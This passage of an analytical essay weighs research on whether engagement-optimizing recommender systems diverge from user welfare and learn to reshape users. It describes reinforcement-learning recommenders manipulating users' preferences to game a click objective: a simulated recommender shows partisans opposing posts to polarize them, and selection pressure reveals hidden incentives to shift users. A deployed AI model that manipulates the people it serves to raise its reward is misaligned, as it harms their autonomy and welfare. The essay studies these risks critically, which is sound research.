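If Netflix had improved for ten years at the rate seen in the 60-day experiment, the number of days on which users played something would have risen by about 13%, roughly three times what the 4% estimate for matrix factorization implies. Either progress has sped up, or gains measured over two months do not fully accumulate over time.

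Netflix is not a social feed, and its catalogue is tiny compared with YouTube's. Ranking should be more valuable when the catalogue is too large for anyone to browse, though the Netflix figures don't show how much more. A 2023 experiment on X also found that the algorithmic feed produced more engagement than the chronological one.

Zielnicki and colleagues found that a Netflix user who is recommended a title is much more likely to watch it than an average user who is not. They attribute 51% of the difference to selection, since Netflix recommends titles to people who were already more likely to watch them. Another 42% comes from targeting, because a recommendation has more effect on the people Netflix picks than on others. Only 7% comes from the effect that showing the title would have on anyone. The system is therefore good at finding people whom a recommendation will influence, at least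 for films. It is weaker where data are scarce. Aridor and colleagues found that two months of improvements did little for the least-watched half of the catalogue, which they attribute to the system having few plays to learn from.

A feed algorithm is superhuman in its scale, speed and personalization. In 2019 YouTube had on the order of a billion users and a hundred million videos. No team of editors could arrange a separate page for each user and rearrange it after every click. The network that Wu and colleagues describe has only about 10,000 learned numbers, far fewer than a language model, and works from predicted behaviour, basic facts about the user and features of the video such as its topic. It can do this without a theory of why a person stays up watching. A friend may understand that person better, but cannot compare them with a billion others. The Netflix baselines are other algorithms,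 not human editors, so they do not show how much better a ranker would do than a skilled person choosing for one viewer.

A feed algorithm is a superhuman optimizer in the sense that it matches content to users in bulk better than people can. It doesn't follow that it understands people or can persuade them.

It also does not follow that recommender systems are misaligned. A Netflix engineer told Vendrov and Nixon that he did not know how to measure alignment, so he could not tell whether his team was making progress. He did not think asking users would solve this, because only a small fraction of them rate anything, and people who say they want uplifting documentaries watch reality crime shows. If a recommender followed their stated wishes and more of them cancelled, he did not know what to conclude about their true preference.

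His difficulty shows up in Netflix's own data. In the 60-day experiment, the improved recommender led people to give 0.57% more positive ratings in total, but the share of played titles that received a positive rating fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues suggest that people were playing extra titles of more marginal appeal. The result could mean that viewers found more to enjoy, or that they spent more time on things they liked less. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about the value of recommendations to users, because engagement can rise through different mechanisms with different implications for welfare. The engineer's objection is a good one against anyone who infers harm from the optimizer's strength alone, but it applies equally to a company that offers rising engagement as proof that it serves its users well.

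## The gap between engagement and what users value

No platform can observe whether a post was worth a user's time. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that companies want to keep people entertained, but can't tell from that goal alone which of some 400 million new posts a day to show one person at one moment. Platforms therefore use a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what they want, usually engagement. The second premise is that engagement is not what users or society value. To support the rest of the argument, this has to mean that raising engagement makes people worse off, at least past some point, and not only that the two aren't identical, which is trivially true.

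### A target that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when an incomplete target does harm. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each. The features compete for limited resources, so beyond a certain point more of one means less of another. Within those limits, a machine maximizes a target that depends on only some of the features.

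Their worked example is a content feed. Its designer cares about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D), and values their sum, U = A + B + C + D. Attention and screen space are finite, so the model sets the limit A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designer tells the machine to maximize A + B. The numbers in the table are invented to fit this set-up, and no feature can fall below zero.

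| Stage | A | B | C | D | Target (A + B) | True value (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Some optimization | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| More optimization | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| The limit | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the target and the true value rise together, because the starting feed has room for more of A and B. The second row is the best feed possible. But the target can still rise past that point, so the machine keeps giving up diversity and well-being until the feed is worse than the one it started from. A designer who checked only the period when both were rising would have good evidence that the target worked.

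Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles down, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. They also prove that the loss has no upper limit, whichever features the target includes, if two conditions hold. First, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. Second, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on each feature are typically enough to meet the second condition.

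How much of this applies to a real feed depends on how strongly the company optimizes for engagement. The theorem concerns a target at its maximum, but a real feed may be short of that point, and may even be in the range where more engagement is good for everyone. The loss in the table is also modest, because well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call content recommendation perhaps the clearest demonstration of harm from incomplete targets, citing clickbait, misinformation, addiction and polarization. Their theorem is not evidence for that claim, since it assumes that the omitted features compete with the target.

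The theorem also assumes that the target never changes, whereas X has adjusted its weights repeatedly since August. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revision can remove the danger. Each round leaves people better off if the designer always targets whatever matters most at the time, and if the machine neither wastes resources nor changes the world faster than the designer can react. But the designer still needs some measure of well-being to know when well-being has become what matters most. A blunter remedy is to limit the machine's optimizing power, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works that discuss it.

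### When behaviour misleads

A company that cares only about its users' benefit can also go wrong, because it has to infer that benefit from what they do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have wanted more, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

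Their model divides the user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen, and with probability p it goes straight on to the next one. The considered self can leave only when the impulsive self does not react. After each item it still wants more with probability q, and while it does, an item is worth v to it on average. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing. Whatever else the user could be doing is worth W per item throughout. This gives, on average:

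items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the items that followed because the impulsive self kept going. The considered self doesn't open the app if the net benefit would be negative. The table uses v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | p | q | Items per session | Net benefit |
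|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| More tempting | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 9 |
| Much more tempting | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Slightly more tempting again | 0.92 | 0.9 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |
| As original, but interesting for longer | 0 | 0.947 | 19 | 19 |

Two of these feeds keep the user for 19 items, but one is worth 19 times as much as the other. An A/B test that measured only session length would not distinguish them. A company that made its feed steadily more tempting would see engagement rise, then drop to zero once p passed about 0.91. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, along this path, the feed with the longest sessions gives the user no net benefit. In their model, if tempting items are also more valuable, making the feed more tempting can increase both engagement and benefit for a while before the two diverge.

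Return visits give some information about whether users benefit that session length does not, since a user who gains nothing should stop coming back. Optimizing for retention, as Kuaishou does, is therefore a partial safeguard. In this model the safeguard is weak, because the user keeps returning as long as the benefit is above zero, which it still is with the much more tempting feed.

These results assume that the considered self's preferences are the person's real ones, as Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge. The assumption is natural for crisps, but the model cannot establish that it holds for feeds, which would require experiments on self-control.

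*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out what it would take for a user to correct the feed by refusing tempting items. If tempting videos hold someone for ten minutes and worthwhile ones for five, the user has to turn down more than half of the tempting ones before the algorithm gains by switching to the worthwhile ones. Each refusal also gives up whatever small reward the video offered. The effort is therefore worth making only for users who look far enough ahead, and the algorithm in effect trains the rest. The paper finds that the task becomes much easier with a button that takes a little effort to press and signals disinterest to the algorithm. X's "not interested" option is roughly such a button.

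Some wishes cannot show up in behaviour. *The Missing Link* gives the example of people who want fact-checked information. If the feed doesn't show which posts have been fact-checked, people's clicks can't reveal that they want such posts.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

The models show how engagement and benefit to users can differ, but measuring the gap on a real platform requires asking users. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, covering the page so that nobody saw them early. The team also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then viewed both sets mixed in random order and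 reported the emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side.

The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24 SD) than those in the chronological feed. An earlier version of *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that 62% of the political tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38%. Readers also felt worse about the other party after reading the algorithm's tweets, by 0.17 SD, though field experiments are needed to tell whether such feelings last.

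Participants gave mixed answers about what they wanted. They rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the newest tweets, by 0.06 SD, but rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed, so the feed that kept them there longer also showed them political tweets they wanted less. Anyone who claims that engagement is opposed to what users want has to explain why participants slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall.

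Milli and colleagues also re-sorted each person's tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry and hostile. But nearly all the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The re-sorted feed also contained fewer tweets from the other side, whereas the engagement-based ranking had raised their share of political tweets from 11% to 16%. The re-sorting drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them already chosen for engagement, so a platform with a larger pool might do better. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall.

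### Replies to posts that users dislike

One possible reason for the result on politics is the weight Twitter gave to replies, since people often reply to object. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the study of 715 X users already mentioned, examined this explanation. The team recruited Americans to match quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, although Stanford HAI described the participants as randomly selected.

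Participants said how much they cared about each of 19 basic values, such as tradition, achievement and caring. The team took posts from accounts each participant followed, used a language model to label the values the posts expressed, and measured which values made a post more likely to appear in "For You". They then compared each participant's ranking of the values with the order in which the feed amplified them. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders were identical, and −1 that they were reversed.

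People followed accounts that broadly shared their values (correlation 0.302), but the ranking favoured posts that slightly opposed those values (correlation −0.150). The table compares the parties.

| What the team compared with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values that the feed amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
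| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

In a replication, amplification was −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. Users of both parties thought the feed matched their values better than it did.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats in particular reply to posts they object to, and that the ranker treats those replies as signs of interest and shows them more similar posts. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement. But if each reply counted as much as 27 likes, as in the 2023 code, and every other engagement counted as one like, replies would carry about two-thirds of the total weight. The party difference may also arise because engagement across the platform favoured values that Republicans tend to hold.

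The evidence on replies is thin. The team had value labels for 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, and only about 65 of these (6.8%) were replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism needs a causal test with more data. Stanford HAI goes further than the study when it reports that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Most of the engagement was likes and reposts, and these matched people's values. A questionnaire about values is also an indirect guide to what someone wants to read, since a person who puts caring first may use X for football and jokes. However, the accounts people chose to follow did reflect their values, so the questionnaire had some relevance.

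X did not respond to a request for comment, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but its former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded in a post. He conceded that the model's predictions of replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts that provoke people into reacting, and that the company had known that angry replies led to more of it. A month earlier, X had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends, which Bier said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If that figure is right, it is stronger evidence than the correlations, because X altered one part of the ranking and saw the feed change. Bier's post, as 404 Media quotes it, does not explain how X measured the fall.

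### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook had run into a similar problem with comments years earlier, when it tried to replace a poor proxy for what users value with a better one. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", especially among friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it.

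In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported on the results, using internal documents taken by Frances Haugen, a former product manager. Facebook measured success in points. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30, with multipliers for the relationship between the people. Substantial comments are a reasonable sign of conversation between friends, but infuriating posts also attract them.

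According to the documents, Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it now spread further. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. Staff proposed remedies, and Facebook adopted one for political and health content, removing a boost for posts it predicted would be reshared in long chains. According to an internal memo from 2020, Zuckerberg did not want to extend this to other subjects if it meant a material loss of interactions.

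Facebook answered that the change had done what its name described, by favouring conversations between friends and family over public content. It also said that political division in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. An engineering executive added that people will find ways to exploit any optimization target, and that the company had a team to counter them.

The point about decades of division is fair, but the charge in the documents was narrower: that the new target rewarded angry posts and that political parties had noticed. A party's estimate of its own output is weak evidence of how much the feed changed. The memo is more directly relevant to the second premise, because it shows that the company protected the proxy after its own staff had told it where the proxy failed. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, Facebook had the chance to revise its target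 but did so only partly.

### Whether stated preferences are any truer

The usual proposal is to ask people what they want, and platforms already do some of this. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms. The experts agreed that many companies train models to predict how users would answer survey questions about a post and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can improve retention. If so, listening to users may cost platforms little, though rankings still depend mostly on engagement.

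Many users also like the feeds they have. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that Americans prefer chronological to algorithmic feeds by 46% to 26%, but that the heaviest social media users prefer algorithmic ones by 44% to 38%. This is some evidence in favour of algorithmic feeds, because heavy users know them best. But heavy users may also be the people in Kleinberg and colleagues' model who stay longer than they would choose to, and people who dislike algorithmic feeds presumably spend less time on them. The poll is consistent with all of these explanations.

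Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose more than what they say, because people's answers may not predict their behaviour and they may say what they think a researcher wants to hear. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce this problem by having young adults put together a news feed for an invented person. The participants chose more reliable sources than an engagement-maximizing feed did and found the result more satisfying. However, the study had only 20 participants, selected because their behaviour differed from their stated preferences. Such people seem to have been easy to find, since only four candidates were turned away for showing no gap. Participants may still have wanted to look responsible, even when choosing for somebody else.

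In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) re-ranked people's own X feeds by the values they said they wanted. The new order was almost unrelated to the default one, with an average agreement of 0.06 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The team then asked participants to tell the two feeds apart. According to the project's website, of the same name, they recognized the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time when it was based on a single value and 63.4% when it combined several, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking by stated values would therefore produce a very different feed, but often one that people couldn't identify as theirs. Recognizing the feed also doesn't show that they preferred it.

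The second premise concerns what society values as well as what users value, so even a perfect measure of users' wishes would settle only half of it. Ziv Epstein told 404 Media that feeds in which people see only what matches their own values would be "a very scary and dark reality", and the re-sorted Twitter feed had moved some way in that direction. Some of the conflict between users' wishes and society's values is avoidable. Many tweets tied on users' ratings, and when Milli and colleagues broke the ties in favour of the less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and users still got as much of what they said they wanted. But a reader may think carefully, still want to see attacks on the other party, and not regret it. A feed that supplies them serves that reader well, and any harm falls on other people.

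## Whether a recommender learns to change its users

In the weak form of the third premise, a feed can change what its users enjoy, for example by giving a reader a taste for attacks on the other party. In the strong form, the system changes people because changed people engage more, and Russell adds that it does so by making them more predictable. To test the strong form, researchers have to distinguish changes that the system's objective rewarded from side effects, and the two can look identical.

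### One shift, two explanations

Suppose a feed shows a user two posts in a row. The user clicks on a neutral post with probability 0.30. The user clicks on a first provocative post with probability 0.25, but seeing it raises the probability of clicking on a second one to 0.40. A myopic system compares 0.30 with 0.25 and shows neutral posts both times, for 0.60 expected clicks. A system that maximizes total clicks over both posts shows provocative ones, for 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.65 expected clicks. It accepts fewer expected clicks on the first post because that post changes the user in a way that makes a click on the second more likely.

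If the immediate probability rises from 0.25 to 0.35, the myopic system shows provocative posts too, and the user changes just as before, although nothing in the system's objective rewards the change. Someone who watched only the feeds and the users could not tell the two systems apart. They would also need to know what the two-step system would do if posts had no effect on users.

| Chance of a click on the first provocative post | Myopic system shows | Two-step system shows | Two-step system would show if posts changed nobody |
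|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Neutral | Provocative (0.65 against 0.60) | Neutral (0.60 against 0.50) |
| 0.35 | Provocative | Provocative (0.75 against 0.60) | Provocative (0.70 against 0.60) |

The change in the user explains the system's choice only when the immediate probability is 0.25. Evidence that a feed changed people is therefore not enough to show that the system chose what to recommend because it would change them.

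Over a longer run, the incentive can be strong even when the change is small. If a provocative post costs L clicks now and adds G to the chance of a click on every later post, showing it pays when

L < G × γ/(1 − γ)

If L is 0.05 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, G needs to be only about 0.0056, just over half a percentage point. This assumes that one post is enough to change someone and that its effect never fades. The incentive is much weaker if it takes 200 posts, as in the earlier example.

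The system also has to detect the gain, and a large platform has enough data to do so for a common type of post, though not for most individual posts. Suppose a post raises the chance of a click on each of the next 100 posts from 30% to 30.5%. That adds an average of half a click per user, while chance alone gives the total a standard deviation of about 4.6 clicks. Detecting the difference would take roughly 1,300 people per group, or more in practice, since some people click far more than others. Freitas-Groff doubted that a system could detect the gain because he expected noise to swamp it, but this objection is weaker than he thought, at least for broad categories of content.

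### How selection can reveal a hidden incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in the data a system receives that the system itself has caused. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its audience so that prediction becomes easier. It might drive away people who are hard to predict, or alter what the remaining people click on. Such shifts can be harmless or even desirable, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts.

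Krueger and colleagues say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's score. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. It may not pursue even a revealed incentive, for instance because the problem is too hard. In the worked example with an immediate probability of 0.25, the incentive to provoke is present but hidden from the myopic system.

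Their main finding is that changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even when the objective stays the same. They showed this with two "unit tests", problems so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess is zero for both. However, guessing above 0.5 for the second number removes all the randomness from the first number at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next step easier to predict, which is a small-scale version of the mechanism Russell describes.

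The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. The table gives the learner's reward.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by half a point and lowers the reward at the next step by one point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The team set the discount factor γ to 0, which means only the immediate reward counts, so the learner should defect.

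Ordinary training passed both tests. The team then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a learner at once and repeatedly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Many of the supposedly myopic learners then gave up immediate reward for later reward. This happened more often with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

Krueger and colleagues suggest two reasons. Selection can favour learners that do well over a longer period than the one each learner optimizes for. It can also favour cooperation because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous step too, and so is receiving the benefit when selection scores it. Control experiments supported both explanations. In one, the team used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the value of each action, with γ set to 0 and no selection among copies.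 From a specially arranged starting point, the learner ended up cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Without that starting point, it always defected.

A company's A/B tests also select among versions of a recommender, but much less intensively than population-based training does. Krueger and colleagues used populations of up to 1,000 learners in the dilemma and replaced learners throughout training, whereas a company compares a few finished versions at a time on noisy metrics. The experiments show how A/B testing could reveal the incentive, but not how strongly it does so.

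The team also tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment so that when one learner makes a sacrifice, another gets the benefit. In the unit tests, it reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen with ordinary training. But with a population of ten and replacement at every step, learners still cooperated as much as 20% of the time.

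Context swapping failed in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation, which had ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender had to predict which article a visitor would choose. Showing a visitor an article at the top raised that user type's interest in the topic, and users who were interested in the top article came back more often. The team trained 20 recommenders at a time and selected among them for accuracy every ten steps. Selection produced accurate recommenders sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single user type usually made up the whole audience.

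Only recommenders with more than 60% accuracy caused this extra shift. At low accuracy, selection led to less shift than ordinary training did. If the pattern holds outside the simulation, tests on weak recommenders could give false reassurance about stronger ones.

Context swapping had little effect on the shift here, and it hampered learning when used without selection. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the audiences in different copies become different, so the best recommendation in one copy is wrong in another. They also stress that the shift occurs "by construction", since the program increases interest in whatever appears at the top. The experiment tests whether selection makes the shift larger, on the assumption that users can be influenced.

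### User tampering

The learners in the news simulation did not plan ahead. Kasirzadeh and Evans studied one that did in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023, first circulated in 2021). They define user tampering as manipulating a user's opinions through recommendations as part of a policy to maximize long-term engagement. A system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend, with the same training, if recommendations did not affect later preferences. The last column of the worked example's table applies the same test.

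In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender shows each of five users 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user clicks on left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and on others with probability 0.1. The moderately left-wing user clicks on left-wing posts with probability 0.3, centrist ones with probability 0.25 and right-wing ones with probability 0.1. Two right-wing users mirror these, and a centrist clicks on centrist posts with probability 0.4 and on others with probability 0.2. When a partisan user sees a post from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on their own side's posts, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more partisan.

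The recommender used Q-learning to maximize clicks over all 30 posts. It had no access to the users' probabilities, only to how many posts of each kind it had shown and how many the user had clicked on. With left-wing users, it learned to show centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing posts, which the users were now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Its recommendations could not polarize the centrist, so it kept showing that user the kind of posts they already liked. It followed the same three phases with four users who had not been part of its training.

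Rough arithmetic shows why this can increase clicks. A strongly left-wing user who saw only left-wing posts would click on 12 of the 30 on average. If eight right-wing posts were enough to raise the probability of clicking on a left-wing post to its maximum of 0.75, the average would be 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 clicks. The simulated recommender would gain less than this because it must first learn which side the user is on.

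Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the trained policy with a crude one that chose sources at random for the first third of the posts, then stuck with whichever had the best record. The two earned similar rewards. They see this as further reason for concern, since training kept producing the manipulative policy when others would have done about as well. It could also mean that manipulation added very little to the system's reward. The comparison isn't enough to tell, because the random posts would have polarized some users too. A better comparison would be a policy that never showed partisans the other side's posts.

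They also chose a basic form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy, so that the system would find tampering if it increased its reward. The larger neural networks that platforms use lack this guarantee, so a real recommender might miss an opportunity for manipulation, just as a company's engineers might.

Other researchers have studied deliberate influence. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) gave simulated systems rewards designed to encourage manipulation, but said the thesis was not meant to prove that anyone was doing this. ProRL, a more recent method, is one of a family of "proactive" recommenders that lead users towards a chosen item through a sequence of intermediate suggestions. HyperAI's summary reports that it outperformed earlier methods on three real-world datasets. But a dataset of past choices cannot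 show how a person would have changed after seeing a different sequence.

### Penalizing the shift

The most developed attempt to measure and limit such changes is a paper Russell co-wrote, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). Its model represents a user's preferences and each item as directions on a circle, and engagement depends on how closely the two match. In each of ten rounds, the recommender picks one of six mixes of content and the user chooses an item, usually one that matches well. The user's preferences then move towards ones the user expects the feed to satisfy, though the model also gives weight to their current preferences.

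All the users start with preferences near 130 degrees. The team made users choose less randomly when their preferences are near 80 degrees and, especially, near 270 degrees, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving them there. The simulation therefore assumes Russell's premise that people with some preferences are more predictable and more profitable.

Unwanted shifts are hard to penalize because people's tastes also change for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues therefore specify a few "safe shifts" and penalize departures from them. In one, the user's initial preferences stay the same. In another, preferences change as they would under a recommender that chose at random, which the team treats as an approximation to having no recommender. A policy scores well if the items people choose under it would also have appealed to them had their preferences followed these safe shifts.

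| Appeal of the chosen items, judged by | Myopic policy | Long-horizon policy | Long-horizon policy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under a random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum, before rounding | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon policy won 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but on average the items users chose would have had no appeal to them at the start. The myopic policy pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. The penalized system stayed much closer to both safe paths. Its high total was expected, because the team had trained it to maximize that sum. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement was 30% lower than under the unpenalized long-horizon policy. Platforms work hard for gains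 of a fraction of a percent, so few would accept such a loss voluntarily.

The penalty also discourages some good changes. If a feed introduces someone to jazz and they come to love it, this may count as a departure from both safe paths. A random recommender also influences people, so it only roughly approximates having no recommender.

Carroll and colleagues propose that companies estimate how a recommender would shift users' preferences before launching it, by fitting a model of how users change to records of past behaviour. In the simulation, where the true preferences were known, this method ranked the penalized and unpenalized policies correctly but overrated the unpenalized one, scoring it 8.91 instead of 6.33. An audit of this kind would have detected the problem but understated it. Real users may be harder to model than simulated ones, because their beliefs about the world affect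 what they want.

The paper uses a set-up chosen so that a long-horizon system would act on the incentive. It does not claim to have found manipulation on a real platform, and it says that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

All of these simulations assume that users can be shifted, which limits what we can learn from them about people. They show that common learning methods can find and use a way of changing users if one exists and increases their reward enough. Whether one exists on a real feed depends on facts about people that the programmers had to assume. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) shows how much the assumptions matter. When simulated users were highly susceptible and could see only two opposite kinds of extreme content, engagement exceeded 90% and the population became severely polarized.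 When the content also included neutral posts, these could go viral and make opinions more moderate.

### Whether extreme users are more predictable

Russell's mechanism works only if people with more extreme political views are easier to supply with things they will click on. Some researchers have reported results that seem to support this. In the simulations of *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018), recommendations got more clicks from users with more extreme opinions, but this follows from the model's rules for how simulated users behave.

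Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2021), in *The Interaction between Political Typology and Filter Bubbles in News Recommendation Algorithms*, came closer to real politics. They collected more than 900,000 news articles and simulated nine types of American voter from Pew Research Center surveys, with 100 users of each type. Each user received 1,000 recommendations. The more extreme types clicked more often. "Country first conservatives" clicked on over 60% of the articles that the fully personalized systems recommended, a higher rate than moderate types reached.

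Liu and colleagues largely guaranteed this result by the way they built their simulated users. They used the same survey figure to set both how extreme users were and how readily they clicked. If 92% of a type agreed that abortion should be legal in most cases, its members were given an extreme liberal position on abortion and a probability of liking such articles centred on 0.92. But agreement within a group doesn't measure how extreme its members are or how much they want to read about a subject. The simulated preferences also never changed, so the study could not test whether anyone becomes more predictable by becoming more extreme.

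Evidence from human participants is more relevant. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes an experiment in which people with more extreme views engaged more actively with news. Participants also tended to click on articles that shared their political position. If this is true of real feeds, a system that maximizes engagement could increase it by making people more extreme, even if they became no easier to predict. However, interest in politics may explain the difference, since people who care more about politics may both hold stronger views and click more. In that case, pushing an uninterested person to an extreme position might not increase their clicks.

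Some evidence also counts against a general link between unusual tastes and predictability. *Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering-Based Multimedia Recommender Systems* (2022) tested four methods on records of music, films, books and anime. In all four datasets, the predictions were least accurate for people with little interest in popular items. This counts only weakly against Russell, because an obscure taste in music is not political extremism, and a partisan may be quite typical of a large group. But he cannot support his claim by appealing to unusual tastes in general.

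No one seems to have shown, on a live platform, that people with more extreme views are more predictable than others who are equally interested in politics and equally active overall. Nor has anyone shown that a person becomes more predictable after moving to an extreme.

### What live systems have shown

Platforms have used reinforcement learning in other recommender systems too. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes one in production at YouTube. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes applying the approach to podcasts at Spotify, where outcomes took weeks or months to appear.

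Pinterest comes close to saying that it aims to change its users. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) observes that keeping users depends partly on helping them find new uses for the site, as well as on serving their existing interests, and it adds a reward for finding new uses. Someone who came for recipes and begins to plan a garden has changed in a way that the system's objective rewards. This could be an induced preference shift, or the person may have wanted a garden all along and only now learned that Pinterest was useful for it. Either way, this is hardly manipulation, and it does not make the person's interests narrower or more extreme.

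Long-term gains in engagement can also come from changes in the recommender. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) analyses a field experiment on a live platform in which an intervention had lasting effects on engagement. It attributes these effects at least partly to new data from the intervention, which corrected the system's inaccurate estimates of what users liked. A researcher who saw only that people clicked more afterwards might wrongly conclude that users' tastes had changed.

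Ordinary A/B tests have the opposite weakness and can miss slow effects. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied recommending items about which the system is still uncertain, on a Google short-video platform with billions of users. They found that standard tests often show no benefit, or even a loss, because the tests miss benefits that come later as more content finds an audience. If tests miss these slow gains, they may also miss slow gains from changing users. Routine testing is therefore less likely to select for a gradual change in people's politics.

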